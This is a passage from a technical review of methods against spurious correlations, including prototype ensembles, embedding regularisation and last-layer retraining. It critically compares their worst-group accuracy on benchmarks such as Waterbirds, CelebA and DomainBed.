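With correct labels, $p=1$ and $r=0$, and the prototype's background coordinate is zero. With random labels, $p$ and $r$ are both 0.05, and the coordinate is $0.9s$, the same as for the plain mean. JTT's flagged images fall between these two cases. Of the 185 waterbirds it flagged, only 49 were on land, so the waterbird prototype would keep a background coordinate of $0.73s$. Its flagged landbirds were nearly all on water, so the landbird prototype would keep only $0.02s$. With these two prototypes, waterbirds on land are misclassified once $s$ exceeds 1.40, compared with 1.05 for plain means. False alarms do more harm here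 than in JTT because an equal-weight mean gives the flagged set half the weight.

Li and colleagues' NSF, which flags images closer to another class's mean, also moves every example towards the equal-weight mean of its own class. It does this by learning one scale and shift per feature, shared by all classes. In the two-coordinate example, the best solution multiplies the background coordinate by zero and leaves the bird coordinate unchanged. On Waterbirds, this transformation alone raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 87.9%, and resampling the flagged images when retraining the last layer raised it to about 91%.

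Li and colleagues also replaced the flagged and unflagged sets with random ones. Worst-group accuracy fell to 74.0%, and average accuracy fell from 95.7% to 90.6%. They attribute the drop to a biased target mean. But NSF learns its transformation on the balanced validation data, so even random sets should give a mean without the background. A more likely explanation is that the flagged images are those that are hard for the network to classify, for whatever reason, and giving them half the weight moves the target towards them. The experiment shows that the choice of pseudo-groups matters, but it is weak evidence that the pseudo-groups correspond to backgrounds.

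### Keeping the groups apart

Averaging the group means still describes a class by a single point. In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) instead keep a prototype for each inferred part of a class. They first classify the training images by the nearest class mean. For each class, they then compute a majority prototype from the correctly classified images and a separate prototype from the images mistaken for each other class. Some conflicting images are classified correctly and end up in the majority prototype, so the method reassigns each image to the nearest prototype of its own class and recomputes the means. A new image takes the class of its nearest prototype.

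In the two-coordinate example with $s=2$, the class means misclassify every conflicting bird, so the method finds all four groups and places a prototype exactly on each, which removes the errors. Zohrabi and colleagues designed the method to detect images that belong to none of the known classes. On that task, it improved the area under the ROC curve by 4.7% on average over the next best method, but this metric does not measure worst-group accuracy.

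A single prototype can be the better choice when there is very little data. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) uses one mean per class because it has only 16 images for each, and richer descriptions would be noisy. It names Waterbirds as a case where several prototypes should help, though they would require storing more vectors.

### How Diverse Prototypical Ensembles work

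To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, do not try to identify the groups. Their method (DPE) replaces the last layer with 15 prototype classifiers, each with one learned prototype per class, and pushes these classifiers to differ:

1. They train an encoder with ERM on the training set and freeze it.
2. For each new classifier, they draw a random subset of the validation data with equal numbers from each class. If they have group labels, they balance the groups instead.
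3. They start its prototypes at small random values and train them to classify this subset, with a penalty for resembling the prototypes of earlier classifiers.
4. They freeze these prototypes and train the next classifier.

Classifier $j$ has a prototype $p_j^{(k)}$ for each class $k$ and turns distances into class probabilities with a softmax, as in the basic prototype loss. It scales the feature vector and the prototype to length one, then multiplies the plain distance between them, instead of the squared one, by a learned factor and divides it by a temperature. Each classifier's boundary between two classes is still flat, so only a combination of classifiers can have a curved boundary.

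The penalty for the $n$-th classifier, with $d$ the number of features, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPS}}=\sum_{k}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{|\langle p_i^{(k)},p_j^{(k)}\rangle|}{n\,d}$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over the first $n$ classifiers. It is zero when all prototypes of a class are at right angles to each other. It compares prototypes at their full length, whereas the classifiers ignore length, so shortening a prototype also lowers the penalty without changing any prediction. The random subsets add a second source of variety.

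DPE averages the 15 probabilities for each class and picks the class with the highest average. Suppose five classifiers give a waterbird on land a 90% probability of being a waterbird and ten give it 40%. The average is 57%, so DPE classifies the bird correctly, while a majority vote would not. A few classifiers that classify a rare group correctly can outweigh the others if they are confident enough.

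### Results on nine datasets

Besides Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments, MultiNLI, CheXpert and Living17, To and colleagues used MetaShift, ImageNetBG and NICO++. MetaShift contains cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. ImageNetBG changes the backgrounds of ordinary photographs, and NICO++ shows objects in contexts that may be missing from training. In their version of Living17, the test images show subtypes absent from training. ImageNetBG and Living17 have no attribute labels, so worst-group accuracy on them is presumably the accuracy on the worst class.

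The table uses the better of two encoders, with stronger image alterations and longer training. The columns for other methods show the best result in To and colleagues' comparison, sometimes with a different encoder:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | DPE, no group labels | Best other method, no group labels | DPE, group labels | Best other method, group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.9 | 94.1 | 90.4 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
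| CelebA | 66.5 | 84.6 | 82.9 | 90.3 | 90.2 |
| CivilComments | 69.4 | 68.9 | 68.7 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| MultiNLI | 66.5 | 70.9 | 73.4 | 75.3 | 77.8 |
| MetaShift | 80.0 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 91.7 | 85.1 |
| CheXpert | 75.6 | 76.8 | 75.8 | 76.0 | 75.4 |
| ImageNetBG | 86.4 | 88.1 | 78.2 | – | – |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 50.0 | 38.0 | – | – |
| Living17 | 53.3 | 63.0 | – | – | – |

Other methods outperform DPE on both text datasets. On CivilComments, DPE scores slightly below ERM without group labels and below simple group reweighting with them. On MultiNLI, it scores below automatic feature reweighting, which refits the last layer with more emphasis on examples the ERM model handles badly. With group labels, group DRO also outperforms DPE on MultiNLI. On MetaShift, DPE beats class-balanced last-layer retraining only with group labels.

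Group labels make no difference on Waterbirds, probably because the validation backgrounds are already balanced, so drawing equal numbers from each class also balances the groups. On CelebA, group labels add nearly six points. Even the results without group labels may depend on them for tuning, because To and colleagues say they chose settings by worst-group accuracy on part of the validation set and mention no other rule.

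Two of the gains are hard to interpret. On NICO++, worst-group accuracy was exactly 33.3% in every ERM run and 50.0% in every DPE run, which suggests that the worst group has only a few test images. If it has six, DPE classified just one more image correctly than ERM. On CheXpert, the longer-trained encoder alone raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.6%, far more than DPE added. Average accuracy also fell from 88.6% to 79.4%, so the change may reflect a different balance between the classes rather than better features.

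### How much the extra prototypes contribute

To and colleagues varied the number of prototypes per class on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and CheXpert. Compared with a single prototype, the average relative gain in worst-group accuracy was 2.4% with five prototypes, 3.3% with ten and 3.7% with 15, with no further gain from 25 or 40. If the average gain with 15 applied to Waterbirds, one prototype per class would already reach about 91%, and the other 14 would add three points. Most of the 16-point improvement over ERM would then come from fitting a new classifier to balanced data.

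Variety among the classifiers matters. When all of them trained on the same subset, accuracy soon stopped rising as the ensemble grew. Training on random subsets helped, and adding the similarity penalty gave the best results. An ensemble of linear classifiers trained on random balanced subsets improved little as it grew and did worse than the prototypes on every dataset, though it apparently had no penalty to keep its members different.

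Other ensembles on the same features came close to DPE on the standard image benchmarks. With group-balanced data, a vote among a logistic regression, a decision tree and a support vector machine reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.6% on CelebA, compared with 90.3% for DPE. Feeding the predictions of these three models to another classifier gave 93.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 94.1% for DPE. DPE was far ahead only on Living17, at 63% against 47% for the best alternative. Its accuracy there also depends on the temperature, and the least favourable setting gave 55.3%, two points above ERM.

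A last-layer refit is a closer comparison because it uses the same kind of balanced validation data. With the standard encoder and group labels, DPE beat the refit by 2.0 points on Waterbirds, 1.4 on CelebA and 11.0 on MultiNLI. But the refit's originally published result on MultiNLI is 74.7%, only 0.6 points below DPE with the better encoder.

To and colleagues have no theory of why different prototypes help the worst group. They asked ChatGPT to describe the ten validation images nearest to some of the prototypes, and it identified themes such as diving birds on open water, gulls standing upright and forest birds in beach scenes. These themes mix species, pose and background, so the prototypes evidently do not divide a class by the spurious attribute alone. But the descriptions are weak evidence, since almost any ten similar photographs have a describable theme.

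### Penalising the background direction

Park and colleagues keep an ordinary last layer and use group means to measure how much it relies on the background. Their method, Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization (SCER), builds its penalty from the two directions in their formula for worst-group error: $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ for a change of background and $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ for a change of class. It trains the whole network to minimise

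$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}}+\lambda_{\text{spur}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}}-\lambda_{\text{core}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{core}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}}$ is the group DRO loss. After cancelling a length that appears twice in Park and colleagues' definition, the spurious term for $m$ classes with last-layer weights $\beta_j$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{\beta_j\cdot\Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\sqrt{\beta_j^\top\Sigma\beta_j}}$$

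and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{core}}$ has $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ in its place. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features, so the denominator is the standard deviation of a class score. The term therefore measures how many standard deviations a change of background moves the score.

The formula behind this loss assumes normally distributed features with the same covariance in every group. It also assumes that changing the background has the same effect in both classes, and that the training data consist almost entirely of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. ERM then places the boundary halfway between these two groups. The mean of the waterbirds on land lies $\tfrac12(\Delta_{\text{core}}-\Delta_{\text{spur}})$ from the boundary, and this distance, measured in standard deviations of the score, determines their error rate. If changing the bird moves the score by three standard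 deviations and changing the background moves it by one, the error rate is 16%. Removing the background's effect lowers it to 7%. If the two effects are equal, the error rate is 50%.

The published loss departs from this theory in two ways. First, Park and colleagues take the absolute value of each coordinate of the differences, which can change the direction of a difference. A true difference of $(3,-4)$ does not change the score of a classifier with weights $(4,3)$, but its absolute version $(3,4)$ appears to move the score by 24. Second, the loss averages over the classes, while the theorem has a single weight vector. If the weights for two classes are exactly opposite, their contributions cancel, and the penalty is zero however much the classifier uses the background. The penalty did change the results, so real networks or the implementation may avoid this cancellation.

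The results are good, but the lead over the best alternative is small. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with Park and colleagues' group DRO baseline:

| | Group DRO | Best other method | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78.6 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| CelebA | 89.0 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| MetaShift | 85.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| CivilComments | 70.6 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| MultiNLI | 76.0 | 73.3 | 76.8 |
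| Coloured digits, 80% correlation | 73.1 | 73.4 | 73.6 |

SCER's 12.6-point gain over group DRO on Waterbirds comes mostly from a weak baseline. In a second comparison, Park and colleagues followed the set-up of an earlier paper that stopped group DRO early. Group DRO then reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.7%, compared with 91.7% for SCER. The corresponding gains were 1.3 points on CelebA and 4.4 on MultiNLI.

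SCER helps more when the shortcut is very strong. On coloured digits with a 99% correlation, it reached 56.0% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 38.7% for group DRO and 47.5% for the best alternative. At 95%, group DRO scored 70.7%, adding either the spurious or the core term alone gave 71.6%, and adding both gave 72.8%. When Park and colleagues replaced the covariance-based scaling with ordinary vector lengths, accuracy was 70.0%, below group DRO, so the penalties did not help without suitable scaling.

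### Labels, cost and missing groups

The three corrections require very different amounts of information and training:

| | Group labels | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight means (NSF) | None, if the pseudo-groups are good enough | A few seconds on stored features |
| DPE | Apparently validation labels for tuning; optional for fitting | About two minutes per prototype on most datasets |
| SCER | Every training and validation example | The whole network, with steps about 50% slower than ERM's |

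NSF and DPE also need a separately trained ERM encoder, which SCER does not. At DPE's rate, training 15 prototypes takes about half an hour. SCER's 5,000 steps on Waterbirds take about eight minutes by Park and colleagues' timings, but the hardware may differ. The table also does not include the work of labelling the groups.

Park and colleagues also tested on coloured digits whether groups inferred by EIIL can replace some of these labels. When the inferred groups agreed with the true ones for over 95% of images, test accuracy was 72.6% with SCER and 68.2% with group DRO, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. At about 70% agreement, accuracy was 65.1% with SCER and 54.6% with group DRO. SCER therefore seems to tolerate wrong groups better, even though it computes its directions from the group means.

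SCER's most distinctive result comes from a test in which Park and colleagues removed every training image of one digit class in its unusual colour. Worst-group accuracy was 59.6% with SCER, 44.1% with group DRO and 9.7% with ERM. Reweighting cannot create examples of the missing group, but SCER can still estimate the directions for colour and class from the other three groups. It can compare the two colours within the class that has both, and the two classes within the colour they share. SCER then relies on colour having a similar effect in the class where one colour is missing.

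This no longer works if both conflicting groups are missing. The only difference left to measure is between the two aligned groups. It equals the sum $\Delta_{\text{core}}+\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, and we cannot separate the two terms without further assumptions. Park and colleagues' theorem describes this extreme case, so the theorem applies most exactly when SCER cannot estimate its penalty.

An equal-weight mean is undefined for a class with a missing group. NSF leaves such a class out when it learns its transformation, while CHORD, Li and colleagues' extension of NSF to several encoders, uses the plain class mean instead. The transformation is the same for all classes, so a background feature that shrinks for landbirds also shrinks for waterbirds. This could correct a class with no conflicting examples if another class has some.

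DPE makes no explicit estimate for a missing group and relies on at least some of its classifiers using features that still predict the class there. Its gains on Living17 suggest that this can help with unseen subtypes of an animal, but a missing group in a spurious correlation is a different problem. If every waterbird in both the training and validation data is on water, a classifier that uses the background fits them as well as one that uses the bird, and the similarity penalty does not favour the one that uses the bird.

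## Refitting the last layer after representation training

NSF, DPE and SpurCon each freeze an encoder and train something small on top of it. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, is the simplest version. It fits only a new last layer, without prototypes or a contrastive loss. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) states the underlying hypothesis that ERM networks learn the core features but give the spurious ones too much weight in the last layer. If that is right, many problems do not need a special loss on the features.

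### Deep feature reweighting

After ordinary ERM training, DFR freezes the features and replaces the last layer with a logistic regression fitted to held-out data with equally many examples from every group. In the standard version, Kirichenko and colleagues take these data from the validation set, keeping every example of the smallest group and drawing the same number from each of the others. They repeat the fit on ten such random subsets and average the weights. On Waterbirds, each fit has about 500 images but 2,048 features, so they penalise the sum of the absolute weights (an $\ell_1$ penalty), which sets many weights to zero. Without this penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

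| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | DFR | CnC | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | – | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 68.9 | 69.9 |

DFR does about as well as group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI, and about as well as CnC or better. However, DFR has an advantage over CnC because it fits parameters to the validation group labels, while CnC uses them only to tune hyperparameters.

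### What ERM features already contain

Kirichenko and colleagues tested what the encoder had learned by showing Waterbirds networks the same test birds against a plain grey background. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation between bird type and background had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained without any birds on conflicting backgrounds reached only 38.4% on the original images but 94.0% on the grey ones. Training on grey backgrounds gave 95.5%, so the shortcut had reduced the networks' ability to recognise birds very little.

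They also found that a network's score for an image is roughly the sum of its score for the bird alone and its score for the background alone. A new last layer can therefore reduce the background's contribution without losing much of the bird's. When they trained the encoder without any conflicting examples and used such examples only for the refit, worst-group accuracy was still 89.9% on Waterbirds and 89.0% on CelebA.

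On Waterbirds, much of this ability comes from pretraining. An encoder trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7% after the refit, while one trained from scratch on Waterbirds reached 53.9%. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, the encoder trained from scratch did better, reaching 85.0% compared with 73.1% for the ImageNet encoder. ERM can evidently learn the core feature by itself when it has enough data.

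Training the encoder with group DRO instead of ERM does not seem to help once the last layer is refitted. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* attributes group DRO's advantage over ERM mostly to a better last layer, because refitting that layer did not improve the best group DRO runs and the core feature was not much easier to decode from the group DRO encoder. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022), a classifier retrained on Waterbirds features had a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% with an ERM encoder and 88.6% with a group DRO encoder.

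Group DRO only reweights examples, whereas a contrastive loss directly changes the distances between features. PruSC's contrastive pruning added about 10 points on CelebA over fine-tuning the last layer on the same balanced subset, so ERM features can be improved when no group labels are available for the refit.

### How much comes from the balanced data

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why refitting had helped in earlier work even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training set. Their experiments did not support their first hypothesis, which was based on neural collapse, the counterpart of class collapse in ordinary training. Under this hypothesis, a last layer fitted to collapsed features would follow the majority groups, and new examples could correct it because their features would not have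 collapsed. The training features did not collapse within the usual training time, or even after more than three times as many steps.

They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for ERM training and for the refit, keeping the amount of data constant. The refit clearly outperformed ERM only when its data were better balanced than the ERM training data. Its worst-group accuracy was also close to that of a network trained entirely on data with the refit's ratio, and the two accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. By this account, a refit is a substitute for training on balanced data that takes less compute.

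A baseline by Kirichenko and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They fine-tuned a whole ImageNet-pretrained network on the group-balanced validation images alone and obtained 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. This recovers 14 of the 18 points that DFR gains over ERM on Waterbirds and 38 of the 41 points on CelebA, so most of DFR's gain on these datasets is available from the balanced images and a pretrained network.

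Regularisation may also matter. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that refitting on the training set itself with a heavy $\ell_1$ penalty improved robustness considerably. Hill and colleagues used no explicit penalty in their refits, so the two findings are compatible.

### When the features are not good enough

A refit cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half, and labelled each image by its vehicle. When the digit agreed with the label in every training image, a refit recognised the vehicle about as poorly as a refit of a network trained on digits alone, which reached 61% accuracy. When the digit agreed with the label in 99% of the images, a refit recognised the vehicle with high accuracy.

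According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ERM learns the core feature well if that feature leaves much less of the label unexplained than the spurious feature does. Otherwise, training can make the encoder's features worse than they were after pretraining. Waterbirds meets this condition because the species fully determines the label. The original Colored MNIST violates it because shape predicts the wrong label 25% of the time and colour only 15%.

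Refitting the last layer may also not be enough, because networks sometimes discard key attributes before that layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They fitted a classifier to features selected from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to medical data and found that it could help the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

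Refitting the last layer can increase a network's reliance on shape far less than full training does. When shape and texture cues conflicted, a network trained on ImageNet followed shape in 21% of its decisions. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81%.

### How ProME works

ProME, by Wang and colleagues, combines special training of the encoder with a refit. Because they report accuracy before and after the refit, their experiments can show how much of the benefit of special training survives it. The method has five steps:

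1. It trains with the ordinary loss for five epochs on the image and text benchmarks. The classifier compares each feature vector $\phi(x)$ with one prototype per class, the class mean scaled to length one.
2. It computes the prototype margin of every training example and splits the training set at the median into a low-margin and a high-margin environment.
3. It continues training with a penalty on differences between the two environments.
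4. It saves the encoder at fixed steps, and also saves the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy so far.
5. It fits a group-balanced last layer on the validation data for every saved encoder and keeps the pair with the highest worst-group accuracy.

With two classes, the prototype margin of an example with label $y$ is

$$s(x;y) = \cos(\phi(x),\mu_y) - \cos(\phi(x),\mu_{1-y})$$

It is negative when the example is closer to the prototype of the wrong class. The loss in step 3 is

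$$\bar R + \lambda\,(P_{\text{IRM}} + P_{\text{REx}})$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean of the two environments' losses. $P_{\text{IRM}}$ is the penalty that EIIL maximises to find groups, here minimised and averaged over the environments. $P_{\text{REx}}$ (risk extrapolation) is the variance of the two losses. With only two environments, the higher loss is exactly $\bar R+\sqrt{P_{\text{REx}}}$. If the losses are 0.2 and 0.6, for example, the mean is 0.4, the variance 0.04 and the sum 0.6.

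Step 5 addresses a real problem, because accuracy before a refit can be a poor guide to accuracy after it. On Waterbirds, one of Kirichenko and colleagues' ERM networks rose from 24.1% to 88.0% after the refit, while another rose only from 76.5% to 89.5%. But Wang and colleagues fit the last layers and rank the encoders on the same validation set. Although they choose the strength of the weight penalty by five-fold cross-validation, the ranking can still favour an encoder whose last layer fits the validation examples closely by chance.

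### When low margins mark conflicting examples

Wang and colleagues give a condition under which the margin separates the conflicting examples. Multiply the features of one class by −1, so that both classes point the same way, and suppose the result has the form

$$u + Qv + \xi$$

where $u$ is the core part, $v$ the spurious part at right angles to it, and $\xi$ noise. $Q$ is 1 for aligned examples and −1 for conflicting ones. If the difference between the prototypes is $\alpha u+\beta v$, with both coefficients positive, the margin equals

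$$\alpha\|u\|^2 + Q\,\beta\|v\|^2 + \text{noise}$$

The average margins of aligned and conflicting examples then differ by $2\beta\|v\|^2$ if the noise averages to zero in both sets. If the noise in the margin is always below $\beta\|v\|^2$ in absolute value, every conflicting example has a lower margin than every aligned one. The condition therefore requires that the network has learned the shortcut, that the prototypes contain it, and that other variation is small by comparison.

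In the two-coordinate example, a split by rank detects weaker shortcuts than NSF does, because NSF flags an example only when its margin is negative. Without noise, the median split puts all conflicting examples in the low half for any positive shortcut strength, but the low half must also contain many aligned examples.

Wang and colleagues write that, on Waterbirds, conflicting examples make up 68% of ProME's low-margin environment and 1% of its high-margin one. These percentages can't describe the training set, where only 240 of 4,795 images conflict. Even if all 240 were in the low-margin half, they would make up only about 10% of it.

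The 68% must come from the test set, since the accompanying plots show test images. Half of the test birds are on the unusual background, which fits the two percentages if about 73% of the test images fall into the low-margin environment. In that case, the threshold would not be the median margin of the test images, and Wang and colleagues may have carried it over from training.

For the training set, they report a balanced accuracy of 0.74, which is the average of the share of conflicting images in the low half and the share of aligned images in the high half. This implies approximately the following split:

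| | Conflicting | Aligned | Conflicting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-margin half | 229 | 2,169 | 9.6% |
| High-margin half | 11 | 2,386 | 0.5% |

The highest balanced accuracy any median split of this training set could have is 0.76, so the margin orders the images nearly as well as possible. But more than 90% of the images in the environment meant to represent the conflicting examples are still aligned.

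The same imbalance undermines ProME's guarantee for the true groups. Under that guarantee, the worst group's error rate is at most the higher of the two environments' error rates plus $\rho$, provided every group lies within a total variation distance $\rho$ of some environment. Waterbirds on land make up 100% of their own group but at most 56 of about 2,400 images, or 2.3%, in either environment. Therefore $\rho$ is at least 0.977, and the theorem cannot guarantee a worst-group accuracy above 2.3%. Wang and colleagues state the condition but do not estimate $\rho$.

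### Four ways of training, before and after the refit

The most informative experiment compares four versions of the encoder training on Waterbirds, each followed by the same refit and selection. Two versions split the training set by margin or by loss, using the encoder in training. A third keeps the margin split but sets the penalty to zero, and the fourth takes the margins from a separate, frozen encoder. The table gives worst-group accuracy and its standard deviation over three runs:

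| Encoder training | Before refit (%) | After refit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Split by margin | 78.9 ± 3.6 | 90.3 ± 1.8 |
| Split by loss | 81.2 ± 1.1 | 91.6 ± 1.2 |
| Split by margin, no penalty | 73.0 ± 1.0 | 90.7 ± 1.7 |
| Margins from a frozen encoder | 69.0 ± 3.4 | 90.6 ± 1.0 |

The largest difference between versions falls from 12.2 points before the refit to 1.25 after it, which is no more than the variation between runs. Before the refit, the invariance penalty appears to help by about six points. In a shortened experiment on CivilComments, the largest difference fell from 9.98 to 0.34 points.

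Without the penalty, the method is essentially ERM with a prototype classifier, because the two environments are equally large and the mean of their losses is therefore the ordinary average loss. After the refit, this version scores slightly above the full method. Training with the penalty made the original classifier more robust, but refitting the last layer gave nearly the same result without it.

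ProME's final worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed between 92.1% and 93.1% when the invariance penalty was raised to ten times its usual weight or the prototypes were never refreshed. Wang and colleagues describe this as stability, but it could also mean that encoder training matters little once the last layer is refitted.

Another comparison by Wang and colleagues appears to favour margins, which reach 90.3% on Waterbirds against 86.8% for a split by ERM loss. The margin runs used the true group labels of the training images to compute group-balanced prototypes, so the comparison does not test ProME without those labels. However, the labels cannot explain the whole gap, because margins reach about 90.3% with or without them, while the loss split falls from 91.6% in the other experiment to 86.8% in this one.

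Margins also outperformed losses in a single run without group labels in the prototypes, at 91.7% against 86.3%. The loss split may depend on which encoder supplies the losses, but this is unclear from the experiments. On Colored MNIST, margins led by 1.7 points with a standard deviation above five, so neither signal is reliably better.

The evidence is clearer for refitting the last layer on several encoders and then choosing the best one. On CelebA, a single saved encoder reached 86.9%, while the best from a set saved at fixed steps reached 89.3% and the best from a random set reached 89.9%. This requires several refits but no special training loss.

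### Training labels and validation labels

Accuracy after a refit depends heavily on which labelled images it uses. The lower two rows of the table show results from Wang and colleagues, who held their encoder fixed and fitted the last layer to either the training or the validation set, weighting every group equally. The upper four rows show Kirichenko and colleagues' refits of ERM encoders. Balanced sampling draws from all groups equally often, while equal-size subsets are made by discarding surplus images from the larger groups.

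| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM encoder, training data, balanced sampling | 76.5 | 56.1 |
| ERM encoder, training data, equal-size subsets | 90.2 | 80.7 |
| ERM encoder, validation data, balanced sampling | 89.2 | 67.7 |
| ERM encoder, validation data, equal-size subsets | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| ProME encoder, training data, equal group weights | 73.8 | 87.6 |
| ProME encoder, validation data, equal group weights | 92.5 | 89.4 |

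Validation labels improve ProME by 18.7 points on Waterbirds but only 1.8 on CelebA. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the smallest training group, which is about 25 times as large in CelebA. In their Colored MNIST tests, the gain from validation labels also approached zero as the smallest group grew.

The number of images cannot be the only reason, because Kirichenko and colleagues' equal-size subsets also contain just 56 training images per group and gave 90.2%. They point out that the encoder has already trained on these images, so its features for them differ from those for new images of the same group. A last layer can then fit the conflicting training images through memorised details, so giving them extra weight helps less, as with group DRO without strong regularisation. Discarding most of the aligned images instead removes much of the evidence for the shortcut.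 The two refits also differ in optimiser and regularisation, so sampling may not explain the whole gap.

Less memorisation could also explain why ProME's encoder does so well with training data on CelebA. Under its published settings, it makes about seven passes through the dataset, compared with 50 for the ERM encoder, so it has less opportunity to fit individual images.

### The headline comparison

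ProME averages 87.0% worst-group accuracy across Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. GSR, the next best method with the same access to group labels, averages 83.9%. It refits the last layer on examples weighted by their estimated influence. Wang and colleagues took all the baseline results from earlier publications, so training schedules, tuning and evaluation may differ.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Average |
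|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 | 83.8 |
| GSR | 92.9 | 87.0 | 71.7 | 83.9 |
| ProME | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |

ProME beats DFR by 0.2 points on Waterbirds and 1.0 on CelebA, so nearly all of the difference in their averages comes from CivilComments. Hill and colleagues note that researchers use two versions of that dataset, one that keeps the eight identities separate and one that merges them into a single attribute. Wang and colleagues evaluate on the 16 groups formed by identity and label, but the quoted results may not all refer to the same groups.

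Prototype margins probably did not produce ProME's 8.6-point lead over DFR on CivilComments, because four ways of training the encoder ended within 0.34 points of one another in ProME's own experiment. The cause is more likely something the four share, such as the training schedule, the selection among several encoders or the evaluation. Testing a plain ERM encoder with the same schedule, refit and selection would show how much of the 78.7% depends on ProME's training loss.

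## How much these losses gain over empirical risk minimisation

The accuracy reported for ERM varies between papers by as much as many methods gain over it. Domain generalisation papers mostly use the same test suite but different networks and optimisers. Papers on worst-group accuracy use the same datasets but differ in how they tune ERM and how many group labels they use.

### ERM with equal tuning

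Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed because published results on unseen domains came from different datasets, networks and tuning procedures. They gave every algorithm the same data splits, the same image alterations and, on the photographic datasets, the same pretrained ResNet-50. For each algorithm and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, and they ran this search three times with new random seeds. They then compared three rules for choosing among the trained models: accuracy on held-back images from the training domains, accuracy on each training domain when it was left out of training, and accuracy on the test domain itself (the oracle), which they reject as a benchmark.

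Under these conditions, ERM matched or beat most of the specialised methods. The conference version of the study covers 14 algorithms on seven datasets, and none beats ERM by more than one point on average. Much of the earlier progress had apparently come from comparing well-tuned methods with poorly tuned baselines. None of the 14 uses a contrastive or prototype loss, so the study doesn't test these losses directly, but it shows that a gain over ERM means little unless the ERM baseline is well tuned.

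### Four methods on unseen domains

Wei and colleagues list results for SelfReg, PCL and their own method, DCCL, on five benchmarks, all with a ResNet-50. They chose their DCCL models by accuracy on a held-out 20% of the training-domain data and averaged three runs. Most of the other results come from the original papers. SWAD uses ordinary cross-entropy with weight averaging, and MIRO adds a penalty that preserves the pretrained features but has no contrastive loss.

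| Accuracy (%) | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| SelfReg | 85.6 | 77.8 | 67.9 | 47.0 | 42.8 | 64.2 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| PCL with SWAD | 88.7 | 78.0 | 71.6 | 52.1 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| MIRO | 88.4 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 52.9 | 47.0 | 68.1 |
| DCCL with SWAD | 89.1 | 80.0 | 73.5 | 53.7 | 47.5 | 68.8 |

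SelfReg does better than ERM on three benchmarks and worse on two, and its mean is the same. PCL and DCCL gain 3.0 and 4.6 points over ERM, but weight averaging alone (SWAD) gains 2.7. PCL is 0.3 points ahead of SWAD on average and does worse on two of the five benchmarks. Even this small advantage is uncertain, because PCL's DomainNet figure comes from a rerun by Wei and colleagues and differs from the published one. DCCL is 1.9 points ahead of SWAD and 0.7 ahead of MIRO. MIRO is probably the closest competitor, since most of DCCL's improvement on OfficeHome came from its use of pretrained features.

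HYPO, which is not in this table, reaches 88.0% on PACS with a ResNet-50 and no weight averaging. That is 3.8 points above the table's ERM figure but only 2.3 above the 85.7% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured for ERM. With SWAD, HYPO reaches about 89.0%, roughly one point above SWAD with cross-entropy.

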